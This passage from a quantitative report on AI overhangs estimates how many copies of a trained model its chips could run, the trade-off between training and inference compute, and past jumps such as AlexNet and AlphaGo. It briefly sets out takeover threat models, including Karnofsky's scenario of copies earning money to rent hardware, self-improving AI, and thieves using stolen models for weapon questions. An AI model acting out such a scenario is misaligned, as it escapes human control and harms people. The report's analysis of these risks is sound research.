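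The estimate depends heavily on the computing speed assumed for the brain. At 10¹³ FLOP per second the gap would be 50,000-fold, and at 10¹⁷ it would be only fivefold. The comparison is also inexact because people and models have different abilities. A person can learn a new trade from a few examples, which is difficult for models, but no person knows as much as Grok 4. The calculation also leaves out the part of the brain's learning that evolution did in advance.

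*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also allows for gains beyond the efficiency of human learning, since the brain gets little training by AI standards, much of what a person sees and hears isn't relevant to their work, and some people learn far better than others. The paper's numbers for some of these further gains are experts' guesses, which its online defence concedes are especially untrustworthy.

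One calculation from the discussion of that paper gives only a little over a 50% chance that software has room for at least ten more years of progress at the recent rate. If that room exists, AI systems that improve themselves have a little over a 50% chance of making that progress within a year. The chance of both is about a third, and the true figure is lower because progress would probably slow as it neared the limit.

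The 800-fold improvement in chess engines between Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 took about 25 years, which suggests that available efficiency gains can be slow to reach. But chess programming never had billions of dollars a year behind it. One commenter on Christiano's post also objected that chess has such a long record only because progress was slow, and said that in other areas a single paper had cut the compute needed for a problem by twenty orders of magnitude. No one knows whether training a general AI will be more like chess or like those other areas.

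Finding methods that help only large models takes experiments that use a lot of compute, which could slow the search for better algorithms further and make a cap on compute more effective at slowing research. The strongest reason to expect an algorithmic overhang to be used quickly is that AI systems might soon do most of the searching, but they would need to run the same experiments.

### What would settle it

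The most useful experiment would be Christiano's chess test applied to language models. Researchers would train models with the best methods of 2026 on the compute budgets of 2012, 2017 and 2022, and models with the methods of those years on today's budgets. A large gain at the small budgets would mean that older hardware had an algorithmic overhang, and would make it more likely that today's hardware has one too. A fair test would tune the old methods as much as the new ones and use the same data for both. Anyone could do the small training runs now, but the large ones would cost as much as training a commercial model.

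A cheaper step would be for developers to publish more families of models trained the same way at different sizes. Ho and colleagues had only three families, all from Meta, and most of the uncertainty in their range of 1 to 50 comes from how much those models gained from extra compute. Ten or twenty families could also give them the data they lacked to check whether methods improve faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹.

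## How many copies of a trained model could run

The size of the inference overhang depends on how much computing the training cluster was doing and how much each copy of the finished model needs to run.

### From training compute to copies

Here a *copy* means one stream of text that a model generates at a chosen speed. The number of copies that the training chips could run is

copies = training compute ÷ (training time × FLOP per token × tokens per second per copy)

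Suppose a training run the size of Grok 4's uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its chips perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If the finished model needs 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and each copy writes 10 tokens per second, a copy uses 4 × 10¹² FLOP per second. At that rate, the same chips could run about 14 million copies.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, puts the speed of human thought at roughly 10 tokens a second, though nobody can really measure thought in tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the same chips would run about 3 million copies.

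Many copies of a trained model could run because models learn from so much text. A 2024 forum post, *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, puts the training data of Meta's Llama 3 at 15 trillion tokens. At 10 tokens a second each, about 174,000 copies would be needed to read that much text in 100 days. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, so chips that could train on this text in 100 days could afterwards run about 520,000 copies at that speed.

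A model that learned as efficiently as a person would leave a much smaller inference overhang. If it needed only twenty years of experience at the same reading speed, and the developer trained it in 100 days, the training chips could run about 220 copies afterwards. Byrnes's brain-like AI would be roughly this kind of model. The danger in his scenario comes from all the other chips in the world, which could run the model as soon as someone copied it.

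### What the chips can deliver

Chips usually do fewer operations per second when they run a model than when they train it, but the formula assumes that the two rates are equal. The training run in the example would have needed about 195,000 H100s at 30% of their rated speed. Dean assumes that OpenAI got about 10% when serving customers in 2024. At 10%, the chips in the example could run 4.8 million copies instead of 14 million.

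The main reason a chip does less arithmetic per second when generating text than in training is *memory bandwidth*, the rate at which it can read its memory. For every token it generates, the chip has to read the model's parameters and a *cache* of information about the text so far. In training, it processes a whole passage at once, so it does much more arithmetic for each read. Developers make up some of the difference by running many copies together, because one reading of the parameters can then produce a token for each copy. But each copy needs its own cache, which grows with the length of its *context*, the text the model is working from.

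Suppose the model has 200 billion parameters of one byte each, and the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token of context, a reasonable figure for a model of this size. A server with eight H100s has about 720 gigabytes of fast memory. The parameters take up 200 gigabytes, which leaves 520 for caches. With 20,000 tokens of context, each copy needs 2 gigabytes of cache, so the server can hold 260 copies. An agent working through a large body of code might need 200,000 tokens, which would reduce the number of copies to 26.

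| What the estimate allows for | Copies on the training chips |
| --- | --- |
| Operations only, at the speed reached in training | 14 million |
| Chips at 10% of their rated speed | 4.8 million |
| Also 20,000 tokens of context per copy | 4.8 million (memory would hold 6.3 million) |
| 200,000 tokens of context per copy | 630,000 |

In the last row, memory capacity limits the number of copies long before computing speed does. The server can read its whole memory 40 times a second, so each copy could write up to 40 tokens a second, but the chips would still be using only about 5% of their rated speed. Developers can fit in more copies by moving the caches of waiting copies into slower memory. Even so, Epoch AI's estimate for the Blackwell chips fell 40-fold between short requests and very long ones, which suggests that the loss is still large.

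A developer can also trade copies for speed. Dean works through the choice for 1,000 of the inference chips that he expects a leading company to have in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. With one instance of the model on each chip, they could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second. With each instance spread over ten chips and serving only ten copies, they could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast arrangement produces about a fifteenth as much text in total. (Dean's 440,000 allows 25 gigabytes of cache per copy. A network with the dimensions he gives would need about ten times that without compression, so he is either assuming compression, which is common, or has made a slip.)

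Other factors increase the number of copies that could run. Developers can store parameters with fewer bits when running a model than when training it. They can also train a smaller model to imitate the large one, a method called *distillation*, though that takes more time and compute. A developer usually has more chips than it used for the training run. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's whole fleet was about nine times the size of the cluster in this example (the slack ratio), so it could have run about nine times as many copies if it had stopped everything else.

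### Why larger runs leave room for more copies

Under the Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the best amount of training text is about 20 tokens per parameter. Lukas Finnveden uses this rule in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) to work out how the number of copies that could run changes with the size of the training run.

Call the number of parameters p. Running the model takes about 2p FLOP per token, and training takes three times that for each of 20p tokens, so

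training compute = 3 × 2p × 20p = 120p²

A run with a hundred times more compute therefore produces a model with ten times more parameters, and each copy needs ten times as much compute to run. If the run takes the same time, the cluster is a hundred times more powerful and can run ten times as many copies. The number of copies then rises with the square root of training compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Copies at 10 tokens a second after a 100-day run |
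| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10²² | 20 billion | 14,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 200 billion | 140,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 trillion | 1.4 million |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 trillion | 14 million |

These figures count only operations, so they must be reduced for bandwidth and context, as before. The trend still matters for the overhang debate, because if human-level AI arrives late, from an enormous training run, the developer could run more copies of it on its own chips than if it had arrived early, from a smaller run.

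The rule gives 1.4 million copies for a run of Grok 4's size, a tenth of the number in the first example. That example used 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which the rule would give for a training run a hundred times smaller. The rule fits models from 2022 much better than those from 2026.

### Mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning

A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses only some of its parameters for each token, so V3 needs about one-eighteenth as many operations per token as an ordinary network of the same size. The same training budget can therefore cover many more tokens, and the formula gives more copies.

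Memory doesn't shrink in the same way, since all 671 billion parameters must stay loaded in case a token needs them. A large data centre can share one set of parameters among hundreds of copies, but someone with a handful of chips can't. Mixtures of experts therefore help the developer that trained the model more than a thief who wants to run it on a few stolen servers. Dean avoids the problem by converting every model to a "dense-equivalent" size, the size of the ordinary network that would cost as much to run. This is convenient but leaves out how the cost depends on the number of copies sharing the parameters.

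Reinforcement learning breaks the square-root rule because it adds training compute without making the model bigger. If a developer uses ten times as much compute to train a model of the same size in the same number of days, it needs ten times as many chips, which can then run ten times as many copies. Under the Chinchilla rule, it could run only about three times as many. Dean expects post-training, which is mostly reinforcement learning, to rise from 40% of training compute in 2024 to 95% by late 2027, as developers keep improving the large model they pre-trained in 2026. If that's right, the number of copies will grow nearly as fast as training compute.

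Finnveden similarly expected that models might need to train on long tasks, where a single example could take an hour of the model's work. His formula gives about a trillion tokens a second for a model with 100 trillion parameters trained on such tasks for three months, compared with 200 million for the same model trained on ordinary text for a year.

Much of a reinforcement learning run consists of running copies of the model, so the developer's chips and software are ready to run it at scale before training ends. The developer can therefore use the inference overhang more quickly, and by the end of training will have observed huge numbers of copies at work, though on practice tasks.

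### Published estimates

The best-known estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Using figures from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, he assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times Grok 4's run, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The compute used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google. He expected the copies to earn money and rent more hardware, which could soon bring their number into the billions.

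Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies depends on the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run each copy, and he chose those two figures separately. Under the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10³⁰ FLOP would produce a model of about 90 trillion parameters, and a copy writing 10 tokens a second would need 18 times the compute he assumed. That would reduce his estimate to about 17 million copies. But if reinforcement learning took most of the 10³⁰ FLOP, his original estimate could be about right.

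Finnveden tried to estimate the minimum number of copies that could run. He assumed that a developer used a quarter of the world's 2023 stock of AI chips for a year-long training run that followed the Chinchilla rule. The same chips could then produce about 23 million tokens a second, enough for about 500,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each. A smaller training run would produce a smaller model, and if the owners of a quarter of the world's chips all wanted to run it, they could run more copies, so the largest possible training run gives the minimum. The stock of AI chips has grown about fivefold since then, which raises the minimum to about a million copies. Finnveden says that a quarter is probably too high, because many chips don't have enough memory to run such a large model well.

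Dean's forecast is the only one of these that starts from memory bandwidth. He expects the leading AI company to use 6% of its compute to run AI researchers, mostly on specialised inference chips. According to his table, this would run 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end of that year. His summary rounds the later figure up to a million copies at 50 times human speed. The number of copies doubles partly because he expects the models to shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion while becoming far more capable. The forecast assumes very fast progress and depends on a chip that nobody had built when he wrote it. But his estimate of how many chips the leading company would have has held up well so far. He guessed an average of a million H100e for 2025, and OpenAI's fleet grew from about 0.4 million to 1.7 million that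 year.

Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, counts digital minds rather than copies running at once. It defines a digital mind as an AI system that appears to have traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence. One model that acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds. Shiller expects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with a range of several orders of magnitude. Most would be idle most of the time. If 300 million virtual friends each talked for half an hour a day, an average of about 6 million would be running at once.

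| Estimate | Hardware | Copies | Same hardware at 10 tokens a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky | The compute of a 10³⁰ FLOP run, spread over a year | 300 million | Not stated in tokens |
| Finnveden | A quarter of the world's AI chips in 2023 | 500,000 at 50 tokens a second | 2.3 million |
| Dean | 6% of one company's compute, late 2027 | 600,000 at 430 tokens a second | 26 million |
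| Shiller | Not tied to one developer | Hundreds of millions of roles | Not comparable |

Finnveden and Dean give almost the same number of copies, but Dean's copies would generate text more than eight times faster. The last column assumes that total output stays the same when copies slow down, which is only roughly true.

Shiller also expects demand to limit the number of digital minds more than compute does. If that's right, the world will usually have spare compute, and an AI that found something more useful for the copies to do could run more of them. The 2026 chip shortage is evidence against Shiller's view, at least for agents that work for hours at a time.

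### Thirty thousand agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (September 2026). That is a tenth of the number Dean expects the leading company to run in early 2027, and hundreds of times fewer than the 14 million in the first example.

Anthropic probably had enough chips to run far more copies than this, but an agent uses much more compute than one stream of text at 10 tokens a second. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine agents worked on an AI safety problem for a combined 800 hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts the compute cost at about $18,000. That is $22 an hour for each agent, enough to rent 11 H100e at $2 an hour each, whereas one H100 runs 74 copies in the formula's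 example. If all 30,000 agents cost as much per hour as those nine, they would take up about 340,000 H100e, more than a quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

Some of the $18,000 probably paid for experiments that the agents ran, and the cost of one safety project may not be typical. Even so, the figure suggests that a developer's estimate of how many AI researchers it could run should account for the chips their experiments need. Dean makes the same point in his forecast, where experiments take 35% of the company's compute by late 2027 and running the AI researchers takes only 6%. He doesn't allocate more to running researchers because the extra ones would have no compute for their experiments.

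Anthropic's monitors also analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. An agent uses memory but hardly any arithmetic while it waits a minute for a program to finish, so the number of agents is a poor measure of how much computation the chips are doing.

### Many weaker copies first

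Finnveden uses his estimate to argue that the arrival of human-level AI will be less of a jump than it sounds. He estimates that the world can always produce at least 23 million tokens a second from any model it is able to train. If 50,000 people do AI research (an illustrative number), that is 460 tokens for each second a researcher spends thinking. If each token were worth even a hundredth of a second of a researcher's thought, AI would contribute more than all the humans combined. AI would therefore take over most of the research while each copy was still much worse than a person, by thinking for longer, splitting up the work, or trying many solutions and picking the best.

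In that case, weaker models would already be running on the chips when the first human-level model arrived, which is how Christiano expects weaker AI to use up spare resources in advance. The developer would replace millions of mediocre researchers with millions of good ones, which is a smaller change than going from none to millions. Finnveden also thinks the weaker systems would be easier to supervise, because a human could follow each step of their reasoning.

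The argument depends on whether running many fast copies can make up for a lack of ability, as Finnveden says in a footnote. If it can't, humans would do most of the research until AI systems "get it", and then AI would overtake them by a huge margin. In Anthropic's safety experiment, the nine agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. This result supports Finnveden's argument for problems where a score shows which attempts worked. It is weaker evidence about choosing which problems to work on, because many poor ideas may be less useful there than one good one.

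Finnveden himself also notes that AI may take over one task at a time. If AI does 90% of the work in a research project and a person has to do the rest, even infinitely many copies could make the project only ten times faster. When a new model can do the last 10% as well, that limit disappears, and the extra copies suddenly become much more useful. The overhang would therefore have remained even though earlier models were already using the chips.

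Some evidence suggests that weaker systems are already speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is accelerating the company's research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports the finding that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic also had more chips than a year earlier, so its agents may account for only part of the increase. But if 30,000 imperfect agents have produced a noticeable speed-up, the next model will start from a faster pace, and its effect will be smaller by comparison.

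Finnveden's 2023 post predates models that reason at length before answering. A reviewer pointed out that a model can now use extra compute to give better answers as well as more of them, which makes "lots of mediocre thinking" a less accurate description. Finnveden replied that long reasoning by a weak model is still mediocre thinking that adds up to something better.

### Numbers worth publishing

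A developer could replace most of these calculations with a single test. It would run its newest model on the cluster that trained it, using the kind of work its agents normally do, and measure the tokens produced per second. To let others convert that rate into a number of workers, it would also need to report how many tokens an agent uses per hour and how much compute the agent's experiments use.

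Companies have a reason not to publish this, because the number of tokens a chip produces would give competitors a good idea of the model's size and how well the company's software works. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it didn't want to speed up other developers by releasing confidential information. Its report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its compute, but the number of copies that could run can't be calculated from a count of agents and a share of compute. The outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to bring in could run the test and publish only a range, such as 1 to 3 million copies, which would help competitors much less.

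Outside researchers can already test open models such as DeepSeek-V3 on rented chips, with contexts of 20,000 and 200,000 tokens. This would show how much the number of copies falls in practice as contexts get longer, one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate. They would still have to guess how closely the leading companies' models resemble the open ones.

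## How heavy use of inference compute changes an overhang

A user can have a model use much more compute than usual on a single answer. This often improves the answer, but it occupies chips that could have run other copies of the model. Heavy use of inference compute can therefore shrink an inference overhang. It can also bring out abilities that the model's developer never saw in testing.

### How extra compute improves an answer

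A model can use more inference compute by reasoning for longer before it answers. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), researchers gave a coding agent five programming tasks at several levels of effort. Given the raw description of one bug, the agent solved the problem 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. The success rate was 99.6% when the researchers described the bug in a more structured way, so clearer instructions helped as much as extra reasoning. On most of the tasks, the agent nearly always succeeded regardless of effort, so more compute could do little to improve the results.

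A model can also try a task many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 459 attempts have a 99% chance. This only helps if someone or something can recognise a successful attempt. A computer can run a program against tests or check a formal proof, but it can't check a business plan that way.

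The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, describes a more systematic version in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Before each move, the program ran its network thousands of times to search ahead. With this search it was rated about 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without it, the same network was rated 3,055.

Developers can also split a task among several agents, with one coordinating the rest. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that this costs 1.7 to 4 times as much as using a single agent on data-analysis tasks.

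### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can get the same performance from a smaller training run by using more compute for each answer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated the size of this tradeoff before reasoning models existed.

| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Saving in training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
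| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the last of these rates only in programming and formal mathematics. A developer can also make the reverse exchange, cutting inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more training compute, which is worthwhile for a model with many users.

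In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the trade-off between training and inference compute in newer models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, though the token counts differ only 14-fold. Both ratios fall within the 2023 range for language tasks.

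They also overstate the extra compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters. If that held here, 25 times as many tokens would take only about eight times as much compute.

### Fewer copies of the first human-level system

Ord argues that heavy inference would make the arrival of human-level AI less abrupt, a case he first made in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If developers reach human level by using 100 times more inference compute per task, the chips that trained the model can run only 1% as many tasks at once, which would reduce the 14 million copies in the earlier example to 140,000.

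The number of agents the world's chips can run also depends on how much memory each agent needs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models. If a human-level agent needed 100 times as much memory, the range would be 330,000 to 1.7 million.

Ord also expects the first human-level systems to be expensive, perhaps more expensive than the people they could replace. The copies in Karnofsky's scenario couldn't pay for more hardware until each one earned more than it cost. Before the system changed the economy, policymakers could see demonstrations of it and safety researchers could study it.

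A new AI capability can be expensive to use at first. According to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

The argument depends on whether inference compute replaces growth in training or adds to it. If training stalls at about the level of GPT-5, and reaching human level takes a hundred times more inference compute, there will be few copies at first. But if training keeps improving models as before, the extra inference lets someone reach human level early, at great cost. Cheap copies would arrive when they would have anyway, and the expensive early version would serve as a warning.

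The evidence is mixed on which of these is happening. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of getting the best score on fixed tests has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Higher spending was associated with about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, but it explained much less of the progress in mathematics and programming, where the best models improved only 12% to 14% faster than models compared at equal cost.

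A model's *time horizon*, as METR measures it, is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of AI work at the frontier was rising exponentially. Redwood Research replied that the cost of AI relative to a person, for tasks at each model's time horizon, hasn't increased. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

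The disagreement is partly about what counts as extra inference. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now use more compute partly because they do larger tasks, just as a person costs more to hire for a week than for an hour. Only an increase in compute for the same task reduces the work that a given stock of chips can do.

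Redwood's result suggests that the first AI able to do a month of expert work may already be cheaper than the expert. In that case, heavy inference would shrink the overhang only a little.

### How long a task stays expensive

Suppose the first AI that can do a certain task costs $1,000 each time, and an expert charges $100. If the AI's price falls by a constant factor each year, the wait until the two prices match is

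months = 12 × ln(AI's first price ÷ expert's price) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At those rates, the AI would match the expert's price after 12 to 17 months. The table also shows a much slower fall of 40% a year.

| Expert's price | AI's price falls 10-fold a year | AI's price falls 5-fold a year | AI's price falls 40% a year |
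| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 | 6 months | 9 months | 28 months |
| $100 | 12 months | 17 months | 54 months |
| $30 | 18 months | 26 months | 82 months |

The 40% rate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which compared posted prices per token across all the models on sale and adjusted for quality. It applies to the example only if the task still needs the same number of tokens.

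Price per token can be a poor guide to price per task because reasoning models write much more text. Epoch AI found that the price per token of the cheapest model at a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year between April 2023 and March 2025. Gundlach and colleagues instead multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used on a test, and they studied a later period and far more models. They found yearly falls of 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a mathematics test and 4.7-fold on a programming test. The programming estimate rests on 13 data points, and its range includes no fall.

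Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task. In August 2026, the abstract of *The Price of Intelligence* reported that this price had "stopped falling" because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The November revision withdrew the claim and concluded that the data don't establish a decline. Zhu had applied token counts from a single measurement that summer to every earlier month, so they couldn't show whether newer versions of a test run needed more or fewer tokens. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models in a study by Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost per task had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

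| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Price per token, cheapest model at each level | 9- to 900-fold (median 50) |
| Ruiloba Portilla | Cost of running a set of tests, cheapest model at each level | 73-fold (median) |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost per task | About 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running one test | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token, all models, adjusted for quality | 1.7-fold (a 40% fall) |

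For an overhang, the price of the cheapest model that can do the task matters more than the average price, since anyone running millions of copies would look for the cheapest. This favours the estimates that prices fall 5-fold or more a year. But prices also depend on the seller's profit and the cost of chips. Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, which would let the same chips do more work. If the first human-level system needed 100 times the usual inference compute, a 10-fold yearly fall in price would remove the extra cost in two years. With a fixed stock of chips and algorithms improving threefold a year, removing the extra compute requirement would take a little over four years.

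### Whether the cost burden lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument. Reinforcement learning often helps a model by teaching it to make good use of longer outputs. The developer pays for training once but pays for those outputs every time someone uses the model.

Ord thinks this burden could last because reinforcement learning gives poor returns. He cites two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On a mathematics test, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

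Epoch AI doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, there were few data points, and better training methods can make reinforcement learning much more productive. Its main objection is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December 2025, and the cost fell about threefold, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. In Epoch AI's most optimistic illustration, a task that costs $50,000 at first costs $500 two years later.

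Those savings come partly from distillation, and Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to be more brittle and do better on tests than in real use. Below some size, a model may not be able to act as a general agent. Prices could also rise for a while. Epoch AI expected the 2026 chip shortage to make frontier models more expensive.

Ord and Epoch AI disagree less than they appear to. Ord claims only that there may be an initial period when human-level AI costs more than human labour, and Epoch AI agrees that initial costs can be high. If this period lasts one to three years, heavy use of inference makes the number of AI copies rise steeply rather than jump suddenly.

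### Pushing a released model past its tested level

Heavy inference increases the overhang for a model that is already available. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to keep inference cheap in the models they offer widely, leaving much stronger versions of the same models possible but too expensive for most users. The unused capacity is the difference between the compute testers used on each task and the compute someone else could afford. Anyone with access to the model and enough chips can use that capacity within days, without any training.

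Suppose a developer's testers spent $10 of compute on each task. Someone who cared about one problem could spend 10,000 times as much on it, or $100,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys 50,000 chip-hours, enough to run 500 H100s for about four days. Many companies and all large governments could afford that. Ord thinks the same reasoning makes theft more worrying in some cases. A thief who wants to sell a stolen model would still have to pay for its inference, but a thief who needs only a few answers, for instance about making a weapon, could spend heavily on inference for each one.

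Spending more on inference helps only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every period he studied, and that the runs using the most tokens usually didn't score highest. Models trained with more compute also did better at any level of inference. On most tests, however, scores levelled off at higher levels of inference over time. His data also didn't include repeated attempts with selection, the method with the largest possible gains in the 2023 estimates. Selection requires checking answers, so the risk is greatest for tasks whose answers are easy to check.

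### Rules based on training compute

Ord warns that 10,000 times more inference might make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁷. This would weaken rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the levelling off makes such a large gain unlikely and that these rules remain useful, though regulators should allow for some gain.

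This also affects a pause that stops training but lets factories keep making chips. If the stock of chips grew 100-fold, a country could use all of the increase to let existing models think for longer. If each 25-fold increase in inference compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute, the models could perform as if they had used about 27 times more training compute. Scores would probably level off before that on many tasks.

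A developer can also turn answers that required heavy inference into a permanent gain by training a new model to produce them with little compute, then repeating the process with the new model. AlphaGo Zero improved this way. Ord considers it unclear whether the method would work as well for language models, but if it did, the new model would need less inference and many more copies could run.

Limiting inference directly would be much harder than limiting training. *The Closing Window* notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Very heavy inference would need a large cluster, though, which governments might already be monitoring. As an easier measure, Ord suggests that regulators judge a model by its abilities when testers give it a large inference budget.

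### What would settle it

Developers could publish a curve for each new model showing its score at every level of inference compute, up to the point where adding more stops helping. The curve should cover repeated attempts and groups of agents as well as longer reasoning. It would show how much extra compute could improve a released model's performance, and how many copies would have to stop running to free enough compute to reach a given score.

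Researchers could measure how quickly a new ability gets cheaper by choosing a set of long tasks with known human costs and finding the cheapest model that completes them every three months. They would need to recount the tokens each time, which Zhu couldn't do, and use tasks that developers hadn't trained on. If the first models to complete month-long tasks cost more than human experts and then got 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, Ord would be right about the first year or two and Epoch AI about the years after. If those models were cheaper than experts from the start, as Redwood's data suggest, the inference overhang would be available almost as soon as training ended.

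## Past jumps in AI that drew on accumulated compute and data

Accumulated chips and data contributed to at least four rapid advances in AI since 2012: AlexNet in image recognition, AlphaGo in the board game Go, the language model GPT-3, and the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1. New methods and bigger budgets also contributed, to very different degrees in each case.

### AlexNet

By 2012, gamers had paid for years of improvement in graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, but few machine learning researchers used them. Researchers had also built ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images that people recruited online had sorted into more than 20,000 categories. From 2010, an annual contest gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million training images and ranked programs by *top-5 error*, the share of test images for which a program's five guesses didn't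 include the right label.

AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it for about a week on two Nvidia graphics cards (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, puts the total training compute at about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is about a billionth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

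The results below up to 2014 come from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the later ones come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

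AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet's jump with the earlier trend. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. Another fall of that size would have brought it to 23.4% in 2012, but AlexNet's was seven points lower, a gap of about three years of progress. If the error rate was instead falling by a constant percentage each year, the gap was four years, and if its reciprocal was rising steadily, the gap was six. Two earlier contests are too few to determine which trend is right.

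Every team in the 2012 contest had the same images, but the runner-up's error was 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner, so the images alone weren't enough for the older methods. A graphics chip alone wasn't enough either. In 2011 a team from Amsterdam trained a conventional classifier on one and won a separate contest for locating objects, but its labelling error was 31%.

The rest of the field caught on within a year, and most entries in 2013 used networks like AlexNet. Using up the stock of chips took longer. OpenAI found that most large results used one to eight graphics chips between 2012 and 2014, and 10 to 100 between 2014 and 2016, because researchers had to learn how to split training across many chips. By its figures, a leading network of 2014 took about 17 times AlexNet's compute to train, and ResNet took about 20 times. The winning error nearly halved between those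 two years while compute hardly rose, so by then better designs were doing most of the work. (The figures are for training one network, and some contest entries averaged several.)

### AlphaGo

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, and one of the world's best players, Lee Sedol, in March 2016. Small teams with modest machines built most earlier programs. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two-core processors. Eleven months later, AlphaGo used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui. The hardware already existed, but nobody had used that much of it for Go. DeepMind also had a large archive of human games from an online Go server.

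*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes the method that used this accumulated compute and data. One kind of network proposes moves, another evaluates positions, and the program uses both to search ahead.

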